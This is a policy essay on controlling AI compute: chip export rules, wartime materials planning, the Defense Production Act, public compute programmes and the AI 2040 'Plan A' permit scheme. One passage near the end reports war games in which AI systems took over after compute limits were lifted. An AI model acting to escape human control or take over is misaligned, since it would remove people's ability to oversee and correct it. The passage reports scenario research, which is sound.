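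The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. In the United Arab Emirates, only preapproved buyers are exempt.

| | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Rules in December 2026 |
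|---|---|---|
| Limit per country | About 50,000 H100s for most countries, 2025 to 2027 | No fixed number |
| How officials decide | Approval up to the cap, then refusal | Mostly case by case, with refusal likely for embargoed countries |
| American cloud companies abroad | Up to 25% of their compute outside the allied group, if approved | No limit on the share |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted as a condition of exemptions and approvals | Licence needed above about 760 H100s |

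The new rule is in some ways stricter than the diffusion rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new threshold is less than half the size of an order that the diffusion rule exempted as low-volume. But the new rule is much looser for countries not on the new list, such as India, whose companies can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them if they do not rent too many to China.

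The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access. The bill passed the House but has not become law. If a court holds that BIS needed that bill, it could strike down the controls on renting chips and leave those on shipping them in place.

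Officials also disagreed about the policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, although Commerce published it. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. A foreign buyer's access to chips can therefore depend on which department prevails in Washington.

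### Where refused buyers go

People who want to restrict exports argue that computing power largely determines who can train the strongest models. The two million H200s that Chinese buyers ordered would provide about as much compute as OpenAI has. On this view, the United States and its allies should keep their lead, even if that means losing sales and goodwill.

Others want as much of the world as possible to use American chips. Customers who build on Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which makes it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. If the United States refuses to sell, they argue, Huawei gains customers and money to improve its products. The Trump administration has drawn on both arguments. It wants to keep technology from adversaries and sell it to trusted countries, and it approves of selling older chips to China.

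Nobody enforced the diffusion rule, so it provides little evidence on whether caps drive buyers away. The controls on China provide better evidence, at least on renting. As they tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips served local customers or American cloud companies, and smugglers probably took others. But many were for Chinese companies to rent, which appeared to be legal. The strict limit on China therefore did push demand into nearby countries that had no limit.

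The November rule covers data centres worldwide, so moving to another country will no longer be enough to avoid the restrictions. Chinese companies could still rent small numbers of chips at many separate sites. Twenty unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each would stay below the threshold and provide 14,000 chips in total. These would be useful for running models but not for training one very large model, which needs the chips to work together.

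There is less evidence that restricted buyers turn to rival chips. Chinese companies ordered huge numbers of Nvidia's H200s when they were allowed to, even though they could buy Huawei chips. China has too few advanced chips for its own needs, which leaves little for export. The US government also discourages buying Chinese chips, and in May 2025 it warned companies about the risks of using certain Huawei chips. For the next year or two, a buyer in Africa or Latin America who is refused American chips is more likely to rent from an American cloud company, or go without, than to build a large data centre with Chinese chips.

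The risk is greater over a longer period, because customers who fear being cut off have a reason to pay for a second supplier even if its chips are worse, and their steady orders would help that supplier improve. In the meantime, the shortage weakens the case for spreading American technology. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, an extra sale in Jakarta means one fewer elsewhere, so exports change who uses American chips but not how many people can use them.

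### Could the other countries pool their chips?

Countries that cannot get enough chips alone could build a shared computing centre. The diffusion rule would have made this difficult, because chips counted against the cap of the country where they were installed. Ten countries each allowed 50,000 chips could not have put all 500,000 in one place, and would have had to link ten smaller sites or seek special approval. Today's rules do not have this obstacle, although the host would need licences if it were on the list.

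Money is now the larger problem. Matching the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had around the end of 2025 would take about 2 GW of GB200 systems. At $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $80 to $100 billion, or $8 to $10 billion each if ten countries split it equally. Rich middle-sized countries could afford this, but they would only be matching OpenAI's past capacity. They would also have to agree on where to build, who could use the centre and what to do if one member wanted to rent its share to China. The European Union, which already has common institutions, has struggled to start its much smaller gigafactories.

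A pool for research, public services and national-language models would need far less. It would give its members some bargaining power with American cloud companies and a guaranteed place to run essential services. They would still depend on the United States, because the chips would come from Nvidia or another company under US jurisdiction.

Excluded countries could instead bargain for secure access. In a secure-chips agreement, the countries that control chip production would guarantee supply to other countries. In return, those countries would protect the chips, keep them from forbidden users, and let the suppliers check that they were doing so. The diffusion rule offered a weak version through bilateral agreements that doubled a country's cap. Cullen O'Keefe proposed a broader one in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems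 with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

This is a better offer to the middle group than a cap, because members would get something for the restrictions they accept. But they would have to trust the supplier. In less than two years, the US government announced a limit for most of the world, dropped it, opened sales to China, and placed new restrictions on five countries, effective three days after publication. A government that gave up the chance to buy from Huawei would want a guarantee that the next president could not cancel, and export licences do not provide one.

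## Could a government plan or own the build-out itself?

Under the rules described so far, companies build, and officials decide whether to permit, connect or supply them. A government could instead allocate the scarce inputs itself, or run its own computing centres. The United States allocated steel, copper and aluminium on a huge scale when they ran short in the Second World War.

### When every order had top priority

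American officials began by rating each contract from A to C, with ten grades within each letter, and manufacturers had to complete higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains why the ratings soon lost their meaning. Nobody could blame an official for a delay if he had marked the contract A-1, so officials tended to mark everything A-1. Contractors, who could rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, did the same. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten new grades, and later added higher ones, up to AAA.

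A rating determines which customers a steel mill serves first, but it does not limit how much the top customers may order. A mill that can roll 100 tons and has A-1 orders for 150 tons must leave 50 tons of top-priority work undone. Manufacturers in this position went back to filling orders by date.

The military was also ordering far more than the country could make. In January 1942 the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of industry, added up the year's programmes and got about $60 billion, but thought only $40 billion was feasible. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war administration, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. Building new factories and bases made the shortage worse. Construction took 11 million tons of steel in 1942, while steelmaking capacity grew by about 10%, according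 to Time's *Production Tripped Up*.

The Board then tried to decide for itself how much metal each plant should get. About 10,000 large contractors had to report their orders and stocks, and the Board sent each one an authorisation to buy. The reports exposed a lot of hoarding, but the Board did not have enough staff to process them.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In November 1942 the Board announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, designed by an investment banker named Ferdinand Eberstadt. The Board would divide three metals among a few large agencies, which would do the rest. Each quarter went as follows:

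1. Contractors listed the metal they needed for each tank, ship or engine and sent the lists to the "claimant agency" buying the product, such as the Army or the Navy.
2. Each agency added up its contractors' needs and sent the total to the Board.
3. The Board compared the requests with the mills' expected output and gave each agency an allotment, which it could not overdraw.
4. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
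5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their suppliers, with an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket.
6. The mills honoured these numbers and reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

There were seven claimant agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). Producers of standard goods with many buyers applied directly to the Board. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* points out that the Board allotted the three metals as more than 50 separate products, including 13 categories of carbon steel and 21 of aluminium.

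Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943. Steel is in millions of short tons and the other metals are in millions of pounds.

| | Agencies asked for | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
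| Aluminium | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

Agencies knew the Board would cut their requests, and partly for that reason they asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills expected to make. The Board cut the requests by 15% but still allotted more steel than it expected to be available, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills.

The Board needed many people to do this, and its staff grew from 6,000 to 18,000 in the first half of 1942 and peaked at nearly 23,000 in February 1943. Experienced people were hard to recruit, which may be why the plan did not become compulsory until July 1943, eight months after the announcement. Some agencies also got around the plan. For example, the office that allocated aluminium parts for aircraft overstated its needs for two quarters and did not cut production plans when it received less than it requested.

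The plan also missed some of the tightest shortages. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors, because suppliers were filling orders for parts under the old ratings. The Board was already scheduling the production and delivery of a few scarce parts, such as compressors, and in 1943 it extended this to many more. It tried to trace some of them through every supplier to the finished ship or tank, but dropped most of this tracing in February 1944 because of the paperwork. A government that allocated chips and power but not transformers would have the same kind of shortage.

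### Did the plan raise production?

Many historians have given the plan much of the credit for the 78% rise in American munitions output between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943, before the plan was fully in force, and aluminium production peaked that October. Mills then cut back because orders fell. The agencies were also passing on less metal than they received, which suggests that the allotments were no longer very valuable.

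The wartime mobilisation has been compared to a gold rush. The government paid well and took much of the risk, so companies rushed in. Alcoa, the big aluminium producer, had been slow to expand before the war. Once a government corporation offered it contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants and tripled production between 1941 and 1943.

The timing makes it very hard to credit the plan with the rise in total output. But the purpose of rationing is to get metal to the right users, and total output is a poor measure of that. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite one historian who thought the Navy would have had too little steel for landing craft without the plan. They also looked for signs that industry was using metal more efficiently. Munitions output per ton of steel rose a little after the plan began, but it had been rising before.

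The cuts to the military's programmes probably mattered more than the ration tickets. In February 1942 the Army's supply programme for the year stood at $62 billion. By November, under pressure from the Board, the Army had cut it to $31 billion, roughly what industry delivered. The government could make such cuts because it was the customer, but most AI data centres are built for other customers, whose orders it would have to cut.

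### What the Defense Production Act allows now

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It originally also allowed the government to requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The two main powers left are priority and finance.

The president can issue a rated order, a government order that a company must accept and fill before its other work. He can also control how a material is distributed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without causing real hardship in the civilian market. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* explains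 that the power extends to equipment needed to "maximize domestic energy supply", and that officials could use it to make manufacturers serve American customers before foreign ones.

Priority ratings work well while few buyers have them. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that defence contractors suffered less than other companies in the shortages of 1973 and 1974 because their orders had priority. It recommended extending the rating power to programmes such as energy development.

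GE Vernova makes about 20 GW of gas turbines a year, so a rated order for 5 GW would delay every order behind it by about three months. If officials rated 40 GW of orders, the top-priority orders alone would take two years to fill, and the problem of 1941 would return. The proposal for special compute zones, which would use the Act to speed up turbines and transformers, therefore needs a limit on the total that officials can rate. It also needs suppliers that are subject to American law, since a rated order cannot force a factory in South Korea to ship memory chips.

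For the grid, presidents have mostly used the other power, finance, which covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy. President Biden invoked it for transformers in the White House's June 2022 *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303*. President Trump invoked it in April 2026 for grid equipment and, in a separate determination, for large-scale energy infrastructure. Factories that make gas turbines and transformers could qualify for support, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects*. But ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment Energy Project Bottlenecks* reported that the April orders named no projects, sums or dates.

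The government also has little money for the job. The American Public Power Association points to $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025, which has to cover many kinds of energy project. At current prices, that would buy 400 to 500 MW of new gas turbines, less than half of what a one-gigawatt data centre needs. The money would go further if the government used it to back a promise to buy from a new factory, because that might persuade a manufacturer to expand. Purchases, promises to buy and subsidies worth more than $50 million in total for any one shortage normally need an act of Congress. Loans and loan guarantees above that total need only written notice to Congress.

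Politics affects who gets Defense Production Act money. In October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest payment was for a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The administration had also promised to use the Act to expand an oil refinery in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Both projects may be worthwhile, but neither will increase the supply of electrical transformers.

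The Act can also lapse, as it did in the autumn of 2025, when agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the gap (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). Congress then extended it to January 2026 and later to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Trump was still invoking it on October 22. A turbine factory takes years to pay for itself, so a manufacturer has reason to discount promises made under a law that Congress renews for months at a time.

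A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a five-year renewal. The bill would also restrict the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be weak for energy, because Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025.

### Computers for public use

A government that owns or rents computers can decide who uses them without controlling anyone else's. The main programmes looked roughly like this at the end of 2025:

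| | Capacity | Who may apply | Rule for awarding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | Shares of federal supercomputers and time donated by companies | Mainly US researchers and teachers | Review of short proposals |
| EuroHPC AI Factories, European Union | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Researchers, start-ups, smaller companies, public bodies | Order of arrival for small requests, review for large ones |
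| AI Research Resource, Britain | About 5,400 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Researchers and smaller companies | Short applications for small requests, competitions for large ones |
| IndiaAI Mission, India | About 38,000 chips that belong to private cloud companies | Start-ups, universities, public bodies | Approved users pay a subsidised hourly price |

These programmes are small by commercial standards. If each of the roughly 68,000 chips in the table matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have less than 5% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2. In 2023 the American programme's planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years. At today's costs, that would build a data centre of about 50 to 65 MW but leave no money to run it.

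EuroHPC's procedure combines two of the rules for sharing scarce capacity. New industrial users can get 5,000 chip-hours quickly, without a full review. Experienced users can ask for up to 50,000 on a fast track, and larger projects face a fuller assessment. This uses reviewers' time sensibly, because a bad small award wastes very little. But 50,000 chip-hours equals only 23 chips running for three months, and Colossus 2 could supply as much in about two minutes. That is enough for a start-up to adapt an existing model but not to train a leading one.

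India rents chips from private companies instead of buying them, so the government doesn't have to replace aging chips every four years or so. But when the contracts end, the cloud companies may find customers who pay more. Neither renting nor buying adds to the supply of chips while factories are full. The case for public computing is that hospitals, universities and speakers of small languages would otherwise be outbid, and even a few thousand chips can make a large difference to them.

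### Compute as a commons

Some writers want public computers to be governed by the people who use them. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had shared for generations without ruining them. These systems tended to have clear membership, rules that users could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies these principles to AI and counts NAIRR and EuroHPC among existing examples.

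Ten universities could run a shared cluster this way. Each would contribute money and receive computing hours in proportion, with some hours set aside for poorer members. An elected committee would publish everyone's usage. A group that used its hours for undeclared commercial work might first get a warning, then a smaller share, and lose access only if it continued.

NAIRR and EuroHPC fit the model loosely. Public agencies write the rules for both, so researchers who dislike a rule can complain but cannot vote to remove it. By Ostrom's standards they are closer to ordinary government programmes, although an agency could give users seats on the body that sets the rules.

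Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, also wants compute to be a commons, run by a federation of public cooperatives. He describes AI as rival in production but not in use, meaning that one person's use of a finished model takes nothing from anyone else. That is true of copying the model, but running it takes chips and power that others can't use at the same time, so a commons has to ration everyday use as well as training.

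Access to the models matters too. The rector of the United Nations University warns in the university's report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that people without the computers to run a model may be unable to use it even if it has an open licence. Lovén makes the converse point that if a cooperative has computers but depends on closed models, whoever runs the cooperative decides who can use them.

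He also concedes the main objection to his proposal, that cooperatives move gatekeeping from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules. The War Production Board had this problem when it limited how much newsprint each publisher could have, and the Army wanted it to stop them from printing comic strips too. The Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, refused. According to Gropman, he thought a government that could forbid comics would end up forbidding cartoons and editorials it considered a waste of paper. A committee that awards computing time by project has the power Nelson refused to use and could turn down research that embarrasses its funders.

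The objection is a reason to write the rules carefully rather than leave everything to the market, where cloud companies can refuse a customer without explanation. A public body can publish its criteria, explain its refusals and hear appeals. It can also follow Nelson's example and give each university a block of computing hours for any lawful research, reviewing projects only when the request is very large.

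### Which conditions for planning does AI meet?

The wartime plan had three advantages: it controlled only a few inputs, people broadly agreed on the goal, and contractors could measure what they needed. The AI build-out partly shares the first. Few companies make gas turbines and advanced memory, so a planner would have fewer suppliers to watch than the Board did. But many of their factories are abroad. The Board could rely on American steel mills, while an American planner today would need agreements with South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Germany to control the same share of supply.

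There is much less agreement about the goal. Even in wartime the Army and the Board fought over tractors and spare parts, though both wanted to win the same war. People who want faster medical research, a lead over China, cheap electricity or slower AI development would each divide the next gigawatt differently, and experts cannot settle that disagreement with better data.

Needs are measurable up to a point. A developer can list the transformers, turbines and chips that a gigawatt site needs, much as a shipyard could list the steel for a ship. A government could therefore plan the supply of grid equipment quite well, for instance by guaranteeing purchases from a new transformer factory and reserving part of its output for utilities that serve homes and hospitals. Transformers are useful whichever AI company succeeds, and even if none does, so this would be a fairly safe investment.

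The military could estimate how many landing craft an invasion required, but no comparable list of requirements exists for how many gigawatt sites a country needs. Each AI company wants more compute than its rivals, so its stated need grows when they expand. A planner who added up the companies' requests would get a number like the $60 billion of 1942, but there would be no customer who could cut it in half.

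## Could countries cap total capacity and trade permits to build?

A government could cap total capacity and let companies trade shares of it, even if it cannot tell how many gigawatt sites the country needs. Each share would be a capacity permit, which is a right to own a stated amount of compute or number of robots. The owner would still need planning permission and a grid connection.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

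Permits are secondary in the plan. Its core principles are to prevent AI systems from rapidly building better successors, to publish AI research, to spread the technology widely, and to make it possible to destroy new data centres if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that governments in the scenario add permits later because growth is still fast enough to alarm them.

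### How the permits would work

By 2033 the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year, as AI systems and robots take over more and more work. The countries in the deal, called the Consortium, respond as follows:

1. They confine industry that relies on AI to special economic zones, where inspectors can monitor factories much as they monitor data centres.
2. They let the total of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year.
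3. Each country gets a share of the total.
4. Its government auctions permits to companies, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, and the companies can trade them.
5. The government pays most of the money to its adult citizens as a dividend.

These zones have almost the opposite purpose to special compute zones, which would speed up building.

In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

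Fourfold growth is a loose limit, because the number of AI chips now grows only about 2.5-fold a year. American sites had roughly 11 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and, at today's pace, would reach 5 billion in the summer of 2032 without a treaty. The cap would limit compute only if factories had sped up far beyond today's rate, as the scenario assumes.

Electricity supply might limit construction before the cap does. At the efficiency of today's GB200 systems, 5 billion H100-equivalents would need about 5,900 GW, more than four times the capacity of all the power plants in the United States. Even chips ten times as efficient would need 590 GW. If companies could not get that much electricity, some compute permits would go unused and their price would collapse.

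### Does the money add up?

Suppose the 80 million is a cap on the number of robots Americans may own, up from 20 million a year earlier. The government can then sell 60 million new permits. At $200,000 each, they raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for every American.

The scenario's dividend is $45,000 a person in 2032, but only adults receive it, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* The country has about 270 million adults, so the $12 trillion from robot permits comes to about $44,000 each. The permits alone would almost pay for the dividend if the government distributed all of the money.

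It distributes only a majority of its fees as a dividend, but it also sells compute permits. If 60% of the fees went to the dividend, total fees would have to be about $20 trillion, with about $8 trillion coming from compute permits. That is about $2,200 for each of 3.75 billion new H100-equivalents. The fee looks modest next to the current cost of a complete data centre, roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent, although that cost will fall a lot by 2032.

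The later figures, a dividend of $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040, are harder to believe. If the robot cap kept growing fourfold, Americans could own 5 billion robots in 2035, about 15 each, and more than 5 trillion in 2040. Long before then, the Consortium would have to slow the cap's growth, or companies would stop wanting more robots and permits would be worth little.

Companies would also have to plan for permits losing value. The dividend rises 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while the number of new permits rises 64-fold. If fees grow at the same rate as the dividend, the price of a robot permit falls by about 30% a year. A company that bought one for $200,000 and sold it a year later would lose $60,000, plus $12,000 of interest at 6%. For a robot that works 8,000 hours a year, that is $9 an hour on top of the cost of building and running it. The cap would therefore work much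 like an hourly tax on robots, pushing them towards jobs where they earn more than that.

The dividend could create pressure to raise the cap. A government that owes every adult $45,000 has a reason to sell more permits whenever that would bring in more money, even if its safety officials want fewer. Companies that already hold permits would want a tight cap, because scarcity keeps their permits valuable. The government would also need to limit how many permits each company could hold, as in any auction where large companies might buy to shut out rivals.

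People in other countries do less well. In the scenario, the United States sends an average of $1,200 a year each to about 4 billion adults abroad, excluding China, which has its own boom. This costs $4.8 trillion a year, but an American adult gets more than 37 times as much as one in Kenya. Kokotajlo regards this as a forecast of what American politics would allow. He would prefer a larger foreign share, and equal payments in the long run.

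### How many permits would each country get?

Countries have to divide the total before anyone can hold an auction. Suppose they agree on a world cap of 10 billion H100-equivalents. They could divide it by population, or by how much AI compute each country already has, which is a form of grandfathering.

| | Share of world population | Permits by population | Share of AI compute | Permits by existing compute |
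|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 0.4bn | 75% | 7.5bn |
| China | 17% | 1.7bn | 15% | 1.5bn |
| European Union | 5.5% | 0.55bn | 5% | 0.5bn |
| All others | 73% | 7.3bn | 5% | 0.5bn |

The compute shares are rough estimates from 2025, but better data would not change the pattern. China and the EU each get nearly the same number of permits under either rule. The United States gets 18 times as many under the existing-compute rule as under the population rule, and most of what it gains comes from countries outside the three, such as India, Brazil and Nigeria. For the United States to have its 5 billion, the world cap would have to be about 120 billion under the population rule, while less than 7 billion would be enough under the existing-compute rule.

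China would still care a great deal about the choice, because it compares itself with the United States. It would get four times the American allotment under the population rule and a fifth of it under the other rule. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi describes the view that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that made American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He thinks that if both points are right, there is probably no deal both governments would sign. He also notes that many agreements looked impossible until something made them urgent.

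The two countries' positions are reversed for robots. China makes more industrial and humanoid robots than the United States, so Chinese negotiators could ask to divide robot permits by how many robots each country already has, and compute permits by population. American negotiators could ask for the opposite. If China got as many robots per person as the American cap allows, it would have about 330 million.

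This may allow a bargain in which the United States keeps more of the compute and China more of the robots. In the scenario, the United States locks in some advantage in compute, and China gains access to American research because everyone has to publish. Kokotajlo has no firm view on the terms, and the scenario is vague about how much power each country ends up with.

In principle, countries could correct a bad split of permits by trading them, so the split would determine only who got paid. But the payments would be very large. If the world issued 100 million new robot permits in proportion to population, India would get about 18 million. At $200,000 each, they would be worth $3.6 trillion, not far below India's current annual GDP. Rich countries would have to buy most of their permits from poor ones, and their voters would see the money going abroad.

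The United States and China, the two largest powers, probably would not trade permits with each other. The United States restricts chip sales to China, so it is unlikely to sell China the right to own more chips. Each country's starting share would then largely determine how much it could build.

### What counts as a robot?

A cap also needs a unit. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made these numbers of robots in 2025:

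- 16,000 humanoids
- 81,000 four-legged robots
- 570,000 robotic arms
- 16 million drones
- 33 million wheeled robots

The world produced about 50 million robots in 2025 if every kind is counted, but only 16,000 if the count is limited to humanoids. If a cap covered every kind, 80 million permits would last less than two years at the 2025 rate of production, but if it covered only humanoids, companies could avoid it by putting the same arms and software on wheels.

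A flat fee per robot would also distort what companies build. Nobody would pay $200,000 for the right to fly a cheap drone, but a manufacturer would pay it for one huge machine with 20 arms. Negotiators could instead count robots by the work they can do, much as they could count chips by performance in H100-equivalents. But a robot's work is much harder to measure, since a machine excellent at welding may be useless at laying bricks. Each country would also argue for the measure that gave its own robots the lowest count.

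Chips raise a smaller version of the problem, because ordinary computers can do some AI work. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A would handle this. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double, governments could require permits for consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could use them to train AI. They could also do both and exempt the redesigned chips from the cap.

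### What happened with carbon permits

The best-known precedent is the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Power plants and factories must hand over a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the first three years, governments gave away nearly all the permits and based the amounts on estimates because they lacked reliable emissions data.

In the spring of 2006, the first verified figures from the EU's carbon market showed that companies had emitted less than their permits allowed. The permit price fell from about €30 a tonne by more than half within weeks, and was close to zero in 2007. Companies could not save spare permits for the next period, so they had no reason to hold on to them. Many power companies had also raised their prices to reflect the value of permits they had received for free. The EU later made most power companies buy their permits at auction,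 and since 2019 it has withdrawn surplus permits from the market.

Plan A's auctions would avoid the windfall, at least within each country, but the data would be as bad as Europe's were. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. If countries divided permits by existing compute, each would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it had. If the deal let rivals destroy new chips, a country might instead prefer to hide some.

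Issuing too many permits would be harder to correct than in the carbon market. A company uses up a carbon permit when it emits a tonne, so the EU can fix an excess by issuing fewer permits the next year. But a robot permit covers a machine that may run for a decade. If the Consortium issued 20 million permits too many and companies built the robots, it could reduce the number of robots only by making owners scrap them or by waiting for them to wear out, so it would be better to start with a cap that is too low and raise it.

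Carbon markets were also easier politically, because emitting another tonne gives a country no military advantage over its neighbour, while another million robots or chips could change which of them would win a war.

### Limiting use instead of ownership

Governments could apply permits to what companies do with their chips. The researchers Bornstein and Bedi have proposed an allowance scheme for inference, the computing that a finished model does when people use it. In the basic form of such a scheme, a company's cost is

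C = p(u − a)

where u is the computing it uses, a is its free allowance and p is the market price of a unit of allowance. If C is negative, the company earns money by selling what it does not need.

Suppose two companies each have an allowance of 100 units of computing, and the price is $1 million per unit. One makes its model more efficient and uses 80 units, so it earns $20 million. The other uses 120 and pays $20 million. Each extra unit costs either company $1 million, whatever the size of its allowance, so both have the same reason to save.

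That holds only if the allowance is fixed. If the government gave a company more allowance for each question its model answered, the company would still gain by using less computing per answer, but it could increase its total computing without limit by answering more questions.

A tax is simpler than tradable permits. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend research on a surcharge on model use, collected at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce it through the same systems they use to oversee compute, and that it raises money where people use AI instead of where the data centre is. A Kenyan company that rented an American model would pay the tax to Kenya, whereas under Plan A the permit fee for the chips would go to the US government.

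The tax therefore avoids the hardest part of a global cap, which is dividing a total between countries, but it doesn't guarantee how much compute the world ends up with. That uncertainty matters little to a government that mainly wants money for people who lose their jobs, but a government that fears explosive growth should, by Weitzman's reasoning, fix the amount instead.

### Would a deal hold?

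Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20%. A co-author, commenting on Zvi's review, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at about 50%. Together, these imply a 2.5 to 10% chance that a deal is adopted and holds up until 2040. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

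The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, finds the whole scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Someone who shares that doubt has little reason to support a global cap, and Zvi agrees that such people should oppose the plan. Other critics accept the premise about the technology but doubt that the plan is politically feasible. The plan has China build some of its new data centres in Canada and the United States build some in Mongolia, so that they would be easy to destroy without starting a war. Kyle Corbitt cannot see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Zvi thinks they might if the money were good enough, but the American ballot results of November 2026 suggest that Corbitt is more likely to be right.

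*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) offers the most useful criticism for anyone designing a cap, finding that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this kind of work and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. Governments usually sign treaties to avoid repeating that process for every dispute. Kokotajlo replied that even a loose deal would be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better structure.

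His reply works better for occasional disputes over research than for permits, which would require the Consortium to agree every year on the size of the cap and on whether each new machine counted as a robot. With trillions of dollars at stake, a cap needs at least a default rule for years when the members cannot agree, such as keeping the previous year's total.

Another objection is that the cap permits too much compute. Tom Davidson compares the extra compute to "dry tinder", because companies could switch all of it to a race for superintelligence if the deal broke down. The plan's main safeguard against this is the ability to destroy new data centres. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* also acknowledges that a version which slowed AI mainly by limiting compute would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of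 compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Such a cap would have to be far tighter than one that allows fourfold growth, and would leave much less money for a dividend.

Kokotajlo's team has tried something similar in war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Games that started from a tentative US-China agreement usually went better. In about two of them, though, the players severely restricted compute without making research public, so safety research made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits and AI systems took over. The team has played only about ten games of this kind, and the results mostly reflect what the players find plausible. But the next president could abandon a cap, as the history of the diffusion rule shows.

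### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they both saw a need for "joint guardrails", without explaining what these would be. It also reports that the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement.

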